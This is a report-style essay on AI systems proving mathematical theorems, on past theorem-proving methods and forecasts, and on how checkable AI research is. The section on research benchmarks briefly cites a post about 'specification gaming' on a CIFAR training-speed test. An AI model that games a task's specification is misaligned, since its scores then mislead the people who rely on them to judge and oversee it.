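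Several of the October claims are important. One is a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros only have to stay some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Alpöge's proof implies it, so that claim holds even if OpenAI's manuscript is unsound. The others still need checking. If an expert spent a month on each of the roughly 360 unverified manuscripts, the job would take 30 working years, and many referees would find a month each an optimistic guess. Formalisation can remove much of this work, but it can take a lot of computation. Formalising Fermat's theorem took six billion tokens.

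The harness also affects the error rate. In one of Liu's examples, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 with a second agent as a referee found a correct one in 44 minutes. In another, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in geometry, even with guidance from an expert. The same model inside Liu's most elaborate system found one in 20 hours without help. Liu's group chose these examples to present its systems, so they show that a harness can make the difference but not how often it does.

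### Credit, new ideas and understanding

Nobody seriously disputes that the Lean-checked theorems are true, but researchers have questioned who deserves credit for some of OpenAI's results. In August the company released Lean-certified solutions to ten open problems, including a proof that some group can't be approximated by finite ones in a certain sense. Specialists said key ideas may have come from their unpublished work. The Navier–Stokes dispute was similar. Lean certificates contain no information about where an idea came from, so only the company's records of the model's training data and working sessions could settle these questions.

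The disputes affect estimates of how much the agents achieved. If a model had access to someone's half-finished proof, it solved an easier problem than the announcement implied. But such access can't explain all of the year's results, because there was no known human draft of the Jacobian counterexample or the Riemann proof.

People also disagree about whether the agents had new ideas. Most of the Erdős solutions used known methods, and the August result on zeta zeros combined two existing lines of work. The unit distance proof is the best candidate for novelty, since mathematicians who judged it pointed to its method. The Riemann proof falls somewhere in between. It transfers an old strategy, Stepanov's method, from polynomials to ordinary numbers, and Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But mathematicians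 had known Stepanov's method for decades without making it work here. "Only known methods" is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because a lot of the best human mathematics also combines known ideas in ways no expert had managed before.

A stronger objection is that we now have truth without understanding. Torres reports that Terence Tao sees a range from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean, with the Riemann proof at the Lean end, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. Some mathematicians reject AI in their field altogether, and in September a group of them founded the Association for Human Mathematics.

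Even before AI, however, no one person could understand everything. Nobody had ever read the whole proof of the classification, and mathematicians relied on it anyway. For some purposes it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Over the past century people have proved a great many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then…", and all of those became unconditional on November 21, when the volunteers certified the proof. But to use the proof's method on a different problem, somebody has to understand how the first stage works, or an agent has to be able to apply it without a human explanation.

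## Where the cases stalled, where they jumped, and why

The six cases differ in how long they stalled and what ended the stall. In this table, a stall is the longest period in which a method's main weakness remained unfixed.

| Case | Size of the search space | What cut it down | Length of the stall | What ended it | What people still had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic integration, since 1961 | Small on exam problems, with 5.3 subgoals on average | Recognising the type of problem, then Risch's decision procedure | Over 50 years for integrals with roots | Nothing yet | Code for each special case |
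| General theorem provers, since 1956 | No limit | Resolution, and rules about which steps to skip | 31 years, from resolution to the Robbins proof | Rules made for equations, plus eight days of computing | The problem, an easier target and the settings |
| SAT solvers, since the 1960s | 2^n combinations for *n* variables | Clause learning | About 35 years on one basic method | Clause learning, which Chaff made fast | The translation into clauses |
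| Proof assistants, 1968 to 2020 | Little search, because a person finds the proof | Tactics that fill small gaps | About 50 years of slow, costly work on every page | The AI agents of 2026 | The whole proof and any missing background |
| Neural proof search, 2016 to 2025 | No limit, though GPT-f tried at most 4,096 steps per search | Learned guesses about the next step | Four years, from GPT-f to an olympiad medal | Practice on 80 million statements | Proofs and problems to learn from |
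| AI agents, 2026 | No limit; 650 ideas failed before one run on the zeta function succeeded | Knowledge from training, and splitting the work into small tasks | Months at most | Stronger models and better-organised teams | The problems, some guidance, and a check of the statement |

The stall lengths involve some judgement. General provers still can't handle theorems that rest on many layers of definitions, so one could also say that they have been stuck since 1965. The stalls seem to get shorter further down the table partly because recent methods haven't had time for long ones. Neural proof search began in 2016, so even if a fifty-year stall has begun, it would still look short.

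### Faster machines and new ideas

Hardware alone didn't end any of these stalls. The Robbins proof comes closest to being an exception. EQP's eight-day search would have taken more than two years on a machine a hundred times slower, so it probably couldn't have happened much earlier. But the search also depended on the restrictions McCune placed on it.

SAT solving allows a cleaner test, because people can run later methods on earlier machines. Fichte and colleagues note that DPLL, a method from the early 1960s, was still the dominant method for systematic search in the early 1990s. Yet on their 1999 computer, every new solver beat every old one. The machines of the 1990s could have run much better solvers, but people lacked the ideas for them.

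By the same test, neural networks did need faster computers. Meta's 2022 prover used up to 1,620 days of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip. Going by peak speeds, the 1999 computer would have needed at least tens of thousands of years, so nobody could have built that prover in the 1990s, however good their ideas. But computing power wasn't enough by itself, since a sevenfold increase raised the prover's score on contest problems by less than two points.

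Clause learning is the best example of an idea that ended a stall. It derives new clauses by resolution, which general provers already used. General provers got much less out of resolution because they had no good way to decide which clauses to combine, while a SAT solver combines the ones that led to its latest dead end.

SIN's domain analysis (recognising the type of problem first) fits less well, because it only about tripled the speed. Risch's algorithm was the idea that removed the search, but progress then stalled again because somebody had to program it. Proof assistants are a clear counterexample, because despite many new ideas, from tiny kernels to better tactics, a formal proof in 2022 was still usually several times as long as the original, as it had been in 1977.

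### Libraries and learned heuristics

Mathlib let many people work on one proof at the same time, but there is little sign that it greatly reduced the work per page. It seems to help more when an AI model does the looking up. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program from Meta that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until the checker accepts it or the money runs out. With tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting definitions and testing fragments of proof, a fairly cheap model solved 69 of 100 undergraduate competition problems, compared with 49 without them. Any one of the search tools recovered most of the difference, so the model mainly needed some way to look things up.

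Accumulated data also mattered for neural provers. GPT-f, for example, improved with training on ordinary text. But accumulated data can't explain the progress of SAT solvers, which start each formula from scratch and delete many of the clauses they learn. A bigger library can even hurt a general prover by widening its search.

The remaining explanation is that a general learner took over the writing of heuristics. This fits the agents of 2026 and neural proof search, where retraining Meta's model on its own proofs raised its success rate on a set of identities from at most 36% to 91%. It has recently begun to fit SAT too, as AI agents have improved the solvers. But people had already been improving SAT solvers for three decades, and HAGeo's hand-written rules for geometry show that a learner doesn't always beat a person who understands a narrow subject.

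The stalls had different causes. SAT solvers and general provers stalled because their search trees grew too fast, and they benefited from ideas that ruled out whole branches. Proof assistants and the unfinished parts of Risch's algorithm stalled because they needed more expert labour than anyone would pay for, and no new idea made that labour unnecessary. Machine learning eventually did the work for proof assistants, but it first needed decades of falling computing costs and a large body of human mathematics.

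If a shortage of labour is why the routines for integrals with roots are missing, agents that can write 13 million lines of Lean should be able to write them. If they try and fail, that explanation is wrong.

### Should people build in what they know?

Moses complained in 1967 that AI researchers had moved away from hard subjects such as chess and integration towards general mechanisms, which they tested on toy problems. He was struck by how little knowledge these programs needed. One doctoral student seemed to feel that giving a program a lot of knowledge about its subject would be "cheating".

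Moses's best illustration comes from a program by Thomas Evans for test questions of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", with five figures to choose from. The program worked out how C could turn into each of the five and picked the change most like the one from A to B. Moses suggested finding the change from A to B, applying it to C, and looking for the result among the answers. He found this worked on almost all the problems the program had attempted. When it failed, the failure would at least be a sign that the problem was hard.

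Moses's side has a strong record in integration. According to the documentation of Maxima, a free algebra system, all the major algebra systems still follow the three-stage design of Moses's thesis. The moral in MIT's lecture is that "knowledge can obviate the need for search", and Risch's algorithm is an extreme case. According to the same lecture, work on Dendral, an early program that worked out the structure of molecules, showed that it was often better to put chemical knowledge into the part that proposed structures than into the part that tested them. A language model that writes mostly sensible proof steps is a very good proposer in this sense, though nobody entered its knowledge by hand.

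In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method that relies on search or learning with far more computing overtakes it. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later, and he describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing, which lets methods that can use more of it keep improving while the hand-built knowledge stays as it was.

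Meta's h1 is a fairly direct test of this in mathematics because it doesn't prescribe how the model searches for a proof, whereas Goedel-Architect plans the lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. With the same DeepSeek model, h1 solved 598 of 672 competition problems in one long attempt at each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 with up to four attempts at each and cost about a third more per problem. h1 also solved one of the hardest problems of the 2025 contest for $82 with a single model, while another system had used a special workflow with a budget of $1,000.

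The specialised systems still did better in some cases. MerLean, which has a built-in workflow, proved ten of 23 graduate-level theorems, while h1 proved nine with the same model. With the next version of the model, h1 proved 13, although Moalla and colleagues concede that the newer model would probably have helped MerLean as well. They also can't tell how many of the problems were in the models' training data.

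The way people designed the system around the model also mattered a great deal. The same model solved 69 problems in h1 but only 18 in AxProverBase, which is also a simple loop. In AxProverBase, 42% of the failed attempts to compile a proof stopped at an invalid request to load a library. This can't happen in h1, because its designers loaded all of Mathlib beforehand. They worked on the model's access to Lean and left the mathematics to the model.

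Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton, that learning methods move human ingenuity elsewhere and don't remove it. For example, people designed the structure of image-labelling networks so that they recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also have to assemble the training data. Brooks wanted the total cost of a method to be counted, including this work and the electricity.

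Even in chess, Sutton's leading example, the program with the smaller network and better engineering came out ahead. Leela taught itself the game from the rules alone, using an enormous amount of computing. According to Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, the team behind the conventional program Stockfish then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best and added it to their own fast search. Stockfish has been the top program since, though its success was still a win for learning and search, as Sutton would expect.

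The criticism most relevant to mathematics concerns data. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that a chess program can generate unlimited games, while people have to write the text that language models learn from. It argues that language models work because of both computing and the amount of human knowledge they take in. Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that learning from human text takes far less computation than starting from nothing. Sutton partly agreed in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, saying that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. When Patel brought up the olympiad gold medals, Sutton answered that "the math problems are different", because a program can have the goal of finding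 a proof.

Mathematics lies somewhere between chess and ordinary text in how much programs depend on human work. A proof-checking kernel lets a program generate its own practice, but even AlphaProof started from problems that people had written, and the Fermat agents followed a human proof.

The 2026 systems therefore don't settle the argument, because they have both ingredients in huge amounts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time, and those agents had learned from much of published human mathematics. An experiment to separate the two would start a system from axioms and a kernel, with no human proofs or papers, and measure how far it got. AlphaGeometry came closest, because a program generated its training problems, but people had written its rules of deduction and it worked only on geometry.

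The evidence does support Sutton on a narrower point, that researchers should not prescribe how a program looks for a proof. The hand-built structure of DAPLab's platform was essential to the Fermat run in August, but by November agents had reproduced the proof with general tools. Moses was right that a program needs to know its subject, and the easiest way to give it that knowledge now is to train it on what mathematicians have written.

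### Three patterns and their exceptions

Early success on textbook problems misled people more than once. SAINT's exam problems needed hardly any search, and Wang's *Principia* theorems turned out to belong to an easy part of logic. h1's results still show a gap between exercises and research. With OpenAI's models, h1 solved 670 of the 672 competition problems, 14 of the 23 graduate-level theorems and 8 of 236 problems listed as open.

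The olympiad medals of 2025 are the big exception. Anybody who remembered SAINT's results on calculus exams had good reason to discount them, but within sixteen months a mathematician and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike calculus exams, olympiad problems usually need an idea that isn't in the textbook.

In several cases, solving the core of a problem left a long tail of special cases. The volunteers who studied magmas settled all but 362 of 22 million questions within weeks and needed another six months for the rest. Integration has the longest tail. Calmet and Campbell, in *A Perspective on Symbolic Mathematical Computing and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote in the 1990s that algebra systems had gained little functionality since the early 1970s. They also quote a saying that "AI exports its successes", meaning that once algorithms replace heuristics in a subject, it disappears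 from AI conferences. That probably lengthened the tail, since many of the people who liked hard, messy cases had moved on. By contrast, agents formalised all the special cases in the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, but people had already found the proofs, so what remained was mostly labour.

The third pattern is that when search is fast, stating problems and checking answers become the bottleneck. This goes back at least to 1960, when Wang spent seven hours coding theorems that his program then proved in nine minutes. In the 1990s, Calmet and Campbell noticed users rearranging problems with pen and paper into a form that an algebra system would accept. Meta's h1 had the same difficulty with its open problems. It found short disproofs of what looked like several famous conjectures, including the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago. The Lean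 version of the conjecture was false because whoever wrote it had left out a condition.

Proof checkers can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny false proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running several independent checkers, as volunteers did with the Riemann proof, makes such a proof much less likely to be accepted.

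Checking a result is sometimes fast enough that it isn't a bottleneck. Most integrals can be checked by differentiating the answer. The Riemann proof was written in Lean and used a definition that experts had already vetted, so volunteers could certify it within a day. For OpenAI's unverified October manuscripts, the slow part is still finding someone to read them.

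## Past forecasts of automated mathematics, compared with what happened

The best-known 20th-century forecasts of automated mathematics expected too much of machines, and most forecasts from the past five years expected too little.

### Too fast: 1958 and 1993

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They set the same deadline for a computer to become world chess champion. In the passage quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post, they gave no probability and reasoned from the speed of research at the time.

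EQP settled the Robbins problem in 1996 and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so both took nearly four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed. The date for the theorem depends on which result counts, though. It could be 1976, when the four-colour theorem was proved, although people designed that proof and the computer only checked cases. If the Robbins theorem isn't important enough to count, it could be May 2026, when Erdős's unit distance conjecture was disproved. The theorem therefore came between 8 and 58 years late.

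*The QED Manifesto* (1994) proposed a single computer system that would hold all important mathematics in checked form. It estimated that experts using the software of the day could check mathematics in at most ten times the time a skilled mathematician takes to write a proof at the level of an advanced undergraduate textbook ("within a factor of ten, often much better"). The estimate had no deadline because it was about existing software.

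The claim was about right for textbook material. At the rate Hales gave in 2008, a week of work per page, it holds if a mathematician takes half a day to write the page. At the best rate Avigad and Harrison gave in 2014, a page in a long day, it holds if the writing takes about an hour.

The QED group was wrong about how soon a library would follow. It expected a useful system "in the relatively near term", built by as few as a tenth of one percent of mathematicians, with students contributing at little or no cost. Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, later estimated that the library would take about 140 person-years, not counting the software, and thought this should discourage any small group from trying. According to nLab's *The QED Project*, the effort seems to have died out around 1996, and volunteers started Mathlib in 2017.

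Agents have since far exceeded the factor of ten. According to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours verifying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which works out to about six minutes a page, though on an unknown number of machines.

### Too slow: olympiad gold

Forecasts of when an AI would win olympiad gold are easier to score because they came with probabilities and a deadline. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued with Yudkowsky about this in November 2021 and set out their positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn gold under the contest's time limits at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% if the original challenge's requirement that the AI be open source was dropped.

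Christiano called his forecast a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He wrote that there was practically no trend to extrapolate and that investment in theorem proving had been low. One reader replied with an estimate of 30%. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, which made him uneasy about the bet, though he guessed that most academics in AI would take his side. A play-money market on the same question stood at 58% until a reader bet it down to 40%.

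In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters, who had the best records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and the market resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement. The table scores each forecast by how surprising this outcome was under that forecast, measured in bits. A forecast of 50% scores one bit, and each halving of the probability adds one more bit, so a lower score is better.

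| Who gave the forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 1.7 |
| Market, after the bet against gold | 40% | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's by one bit, so someone who had trusted the two equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. But Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully enough about the question to justify such a large change.

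Christiano did better on a harder question, whether an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads. He gave this a 4% chance and fixed the rule for choosing the problem in advance. It was normally problem 6, but problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, but it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. In 2025 both gold-medal models solved everything except problem 6. One reader had thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold.

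The tournament's forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that models reached, and experts gave 21.4%. These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

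### Too slow: FrontierMath and the surveys

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of difficult math problems whose answers a program can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to early research level. Epoch added the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no model had solved before, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, but the revision can't account for much of a rise this large in 14 months.

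The writer Benjamin Todd checked his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more bullish than most, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd doesn't say which FrontierMath tiers he means, but they are probably Tiers 1 to 3, since OpenAI reported about 40% on those for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

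AI researchers expected research mathematics to hold out for decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 of them in October 2023 when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. Combining their answers gave even odds of these two by the years shown:

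- **2045:** routinely and autonomously proving theorems that today's top journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems.
- **2050:** solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input.

These dates hardly moved earlier as AI improved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predictions for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, but the prediction for publishable theorems shifted by less than a tenth of a year among the respondents whose answers Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared directly. Researchers first answered the Millennium question in 2023. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median date was about 2054, according to Todd. That was four years later than the 2023 median, even though AlphaProof had come within a point of olympiad gold in July 2024. Part of the shift could come from a different way of combining the answers.

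Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within about 17 years when asked to name the year, but within 34 years when asked for the probability of this by given years.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 24 years before the survey's 2050 date. A strict judge could question whether it meets the survey's condition of no human input. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), several mathematicians coordinated the agents, though not as subject experts. Nobody has collected the prize money, and OpenAI said it wouldn't seek it. Even if a clear-cut case took another five years, the survey's date would be 19 years too late.

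*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked its experts an easier question, since an AI only had to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports forecasts of 81% for the most optimistic quarter of the panel and 30% for the least optimistic quarter. The Riemann proof by Alpöge and Claude, which came about a year after the panel's report, fits this wording. If the chance had been the same every year, the median forecast would imply about 6% a year and the optimists' forecast about 10%. Todd, who was on the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

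The results surprised mathematicians too. OpenAI's October release included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and two days later Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) published a comment by Tim Santens, who had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later.

### Why the errors changed direction

Simon and Newell extrapolated from the easy *Principia* theorems the Logic Theorist had proved to important new theorems. That extrapolation was unreliable because search trees grow quickly as proofs get longer.

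Later forecasters knew that success on easy problems often doesn't carry over to harder ones, and some of them may have relied on this too heavily. Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Success on easier problems hadn't carried over for SAINT or Wang's programs, but it did for the models that won olympiad medals.

Forecasters also had decades of slow progress to base their estimates on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so expecting little change usually works well. The olympiad question was one of the exceptions.

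Continuing the trend wouldn't have helped much there, because there was hardly any trend to continue. It would have helped with FrontierMath, if the forecaster had used the right scale. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, adding two points at each step gives 10% after three more steps, while doubling at each step gives 32%. Todd also wasn't sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued.

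The growth in spending was hard to predict from theorem proving alone. Christiano was right that the field had attracted little investment, which left room for a sudden increase. Most of the money went into general-purpose models, which turned out to be good at mathematics, whereas extra computing had done little for Meta's specialised prover. By 2026 the labs were also spending heavily on mathematics itself. Daily Baltic puts the cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run at $10 million or more. Its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to 凤凰网, over 20 times as many as the Fermat agents.

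It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. The recent misses mostly come from not foreseeing how good general models would become between 2024 and 2026. Anyone who did not foresee this was bound to predict too slow a pace on olympiad gold, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems. The misses are therefore closer to one mistake than five, and they are only weak evidence that the next forecasts will also be too slow.

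Some recent forecasts have been too fast. The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress in AI. Two of its writers graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that progress on its quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 at about 75%.

### The forecasts people forget

People remember spectacular errors. *The Logic Theorist and its children* says that Newell and Simon's optimism made them, for a while, "a bit of an embarrassment" to their field. Collections of forecasts often have the same bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five settled by August 2026, only the one about olympiad gold had come true.

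Less famous forecasts have often been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median answers in one survey were mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. The post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a winning bet that few people remember. Commelin's guess that checking Scholze's proof could take a year or more was also about right. Nobody keeps a list of estimates like his, so we don't know what share of past forecasts were roughly right, but it is probably higher than the famous cases suggest.

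Deadlines distort the record in the other direction. A forecast that AI will solve a Millennium problem by 2050 can turn out too slow in 2026, but it can't turn out too fast until 2050 has passed. Simon and Newell predicted success within ten years, so by 1968 it was clear they had been too optimistic. So far, long-range forecasts from the 2020s can only be shown to have been too slow, not too fast.

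## Which parts of AI research can be checked as mathematics can

Mathematicians in 2026 had a nearly perfect verifier in Lean's kernel, and it took little compute to run. How closely the pace of automation in AI research follows that in mathematics depends partly on how much of the research a machine can check that easily and reliably.

AI research consists of several different jobs. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns more if its training text goes from easy to hard. She has to decide whether the question is worth her time, design an experiment, write the code, run it, judge whether the difference she sees is real, and find out whether it holds in a full-size model. The table gives a check for each job. The times and costs for the research jobs are order-of-magnitude estimates.

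| Job | How to check it | How exact the check is | Time for one check | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Wait to see whether the answer mattered | Poor, and experts disagree | Months or years | The whole project |
| Designing an experiment | Expert criticism and a small trial | Fair | Hours to days | Expert time and a little computing |
| Writing code | Tests, or comparison with a trusted program | Exact for the cases tested | Seconds to minutes | Cents |
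| Running the experiment | Logs and automatic alarms | Good for crashes, poor for silent mistakes | As long as the run | Little beyond the run itself |
| Judging the result | Repeated runs, and data the model hasn't seen | Statistical | As long as the run, if the repeats go in parallel | Often dozens of runs |
| Scaling up | One large training run | Good, but only for that model | Weeks to months | Tens of millions of dollars or more |
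| A Lean proof, for comparison | The kernel | Exact for the formal statement | Under 28 minutes for the Riemann proof | A few dollars at most |

Scaling up is by far the most expensive part of AI research to check. Training a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days would take 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at $2 an hour, and would test one recipe once. A suitable computer could check the Riemann proof about 50 times a day, and one check is enough unless the checker has a bug.

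### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for problems where a program can score the answer. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

1. A person writes a rough starting program and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
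3. A language model writes a change to one of them.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. It can start with cheap tests and give the expensive ones only to promising candidates.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the loop starts again.

Unlike GPT-f, the language model doesn't retrain on its successes. Only the database improves.

One illustration of AlphaEvolve is a small piece of AI research. The current program trains an image classifier that is right 86.2% of the time, and the language model suggests a larger network and a standard technique against overfitting. The evaluator must then train and test the new classifier. A check can take from seconds to about 100 hours of computing, so the large run above used enough computing for roughly 720,000 checks, even if each took the full 100 hours. AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand.

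*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most involve finding an object that scores as well as possible, such as a dense packing of shapes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Some of the 36 may have been impossible to improve. Terence Tao, who took part, told the magazine that AI models in general have had "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". This test is better evidence than most because the team reported its failures too.

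AlphaEvolve usually wrote search programs rather than the objects themselves. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates that used little compute. On one fairly simple problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars.

Expert advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve on a problem about sets of points in a finite grid. It found only mediocre constructions until the team told it that a certain better size was possible, and then it found several of that size. In AI research, nobody can give this kind of hint about a result that doesn't exist yet.

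AlphaEvolve has also sped up AI training directly. It looked for better ways to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks for a kernel (here, a small program for one frequent computation, not a proof checker) that Google uses to train its Gemini models. Every way of dividing the matrices gives the same product, so the evaluator only had to time the kernel on real chips. Half of the matrix shapes guided the search, and the other half served as a final test. AlphaEvolve's version was 23% faster on average than the engineers' version and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that. But the search took days, while engineers had needed months.

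Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports later results. Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly to design its AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Google DeepMind chose these examples itself and does not say how many attempts failed.

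In August 2026 AlphaEvolve helped with work that resembles AI research but has an exact final check. The question is how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows with *n*. The school method takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have been lowering that exponent since 1969. The current approach turns this into an optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves a bound, however it was found. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, enlarged the problem from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million and wrote an optimiser for it using methods from machine learning. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimiser, and testing each candidate took about five hours on a GPU. The bound on the exponent fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177, and a calculation in exact arithmetic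 certified it. The human-written optimiser accounts for about 60% of this tiny gain.

### Research tests with a single score

Several tests of AI research now also end in a number that a computer can calculate.

In one task, an agent has to write a program that trains a network to sort small photographs into ten classes with 94% accuracy, as fast as possible on a single Nvidia A100. The record was 1.98 seconds. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models got five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Fable 5 did best. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record, so they had to start from an older program that takes 2.59 seconds.

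As with SAINT and SIN, a speed-up depends heavily on the starting point. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Claude Mythos 5 made a small model train 69.61 times faster in Anthropic's own test. Nobody could speed up well-tuned code that much, and in the photograph test two strong models failed to improve on the record.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results for the RSI Index, a set of five tasks in which an agent does research on language models without help. In September 2026 Fable 5.1 led with 35.03%, at a cost of $1,481, and Claude Opus 5 scored 32.10% at $1,886. Although the tasks are scored numerically, both models were far from the maximum score, which models had reached in competition mathematics.

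### Noise, scale and importance

Most AI experiments give noisier results than a proof-checking kernel does. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program produce slightly different models. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect and keeps the one with the best score, that score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical run's.

Repeating the runs exposes such flukes, but it takes a lot of computing. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement half as large as the random variation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about 63 runs each of the old and new versions. Those runs take about four minutes in total if each lasts two seconds, and 630 GPU-hours if each uses five. Repeating the $144 million run that many times would cost $18 billion.

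Experienced researchers also misjudge results. Anthropic found that several large gains people credited to its model Claude Mythos Preview in the first weeks of internal use did not hold up.

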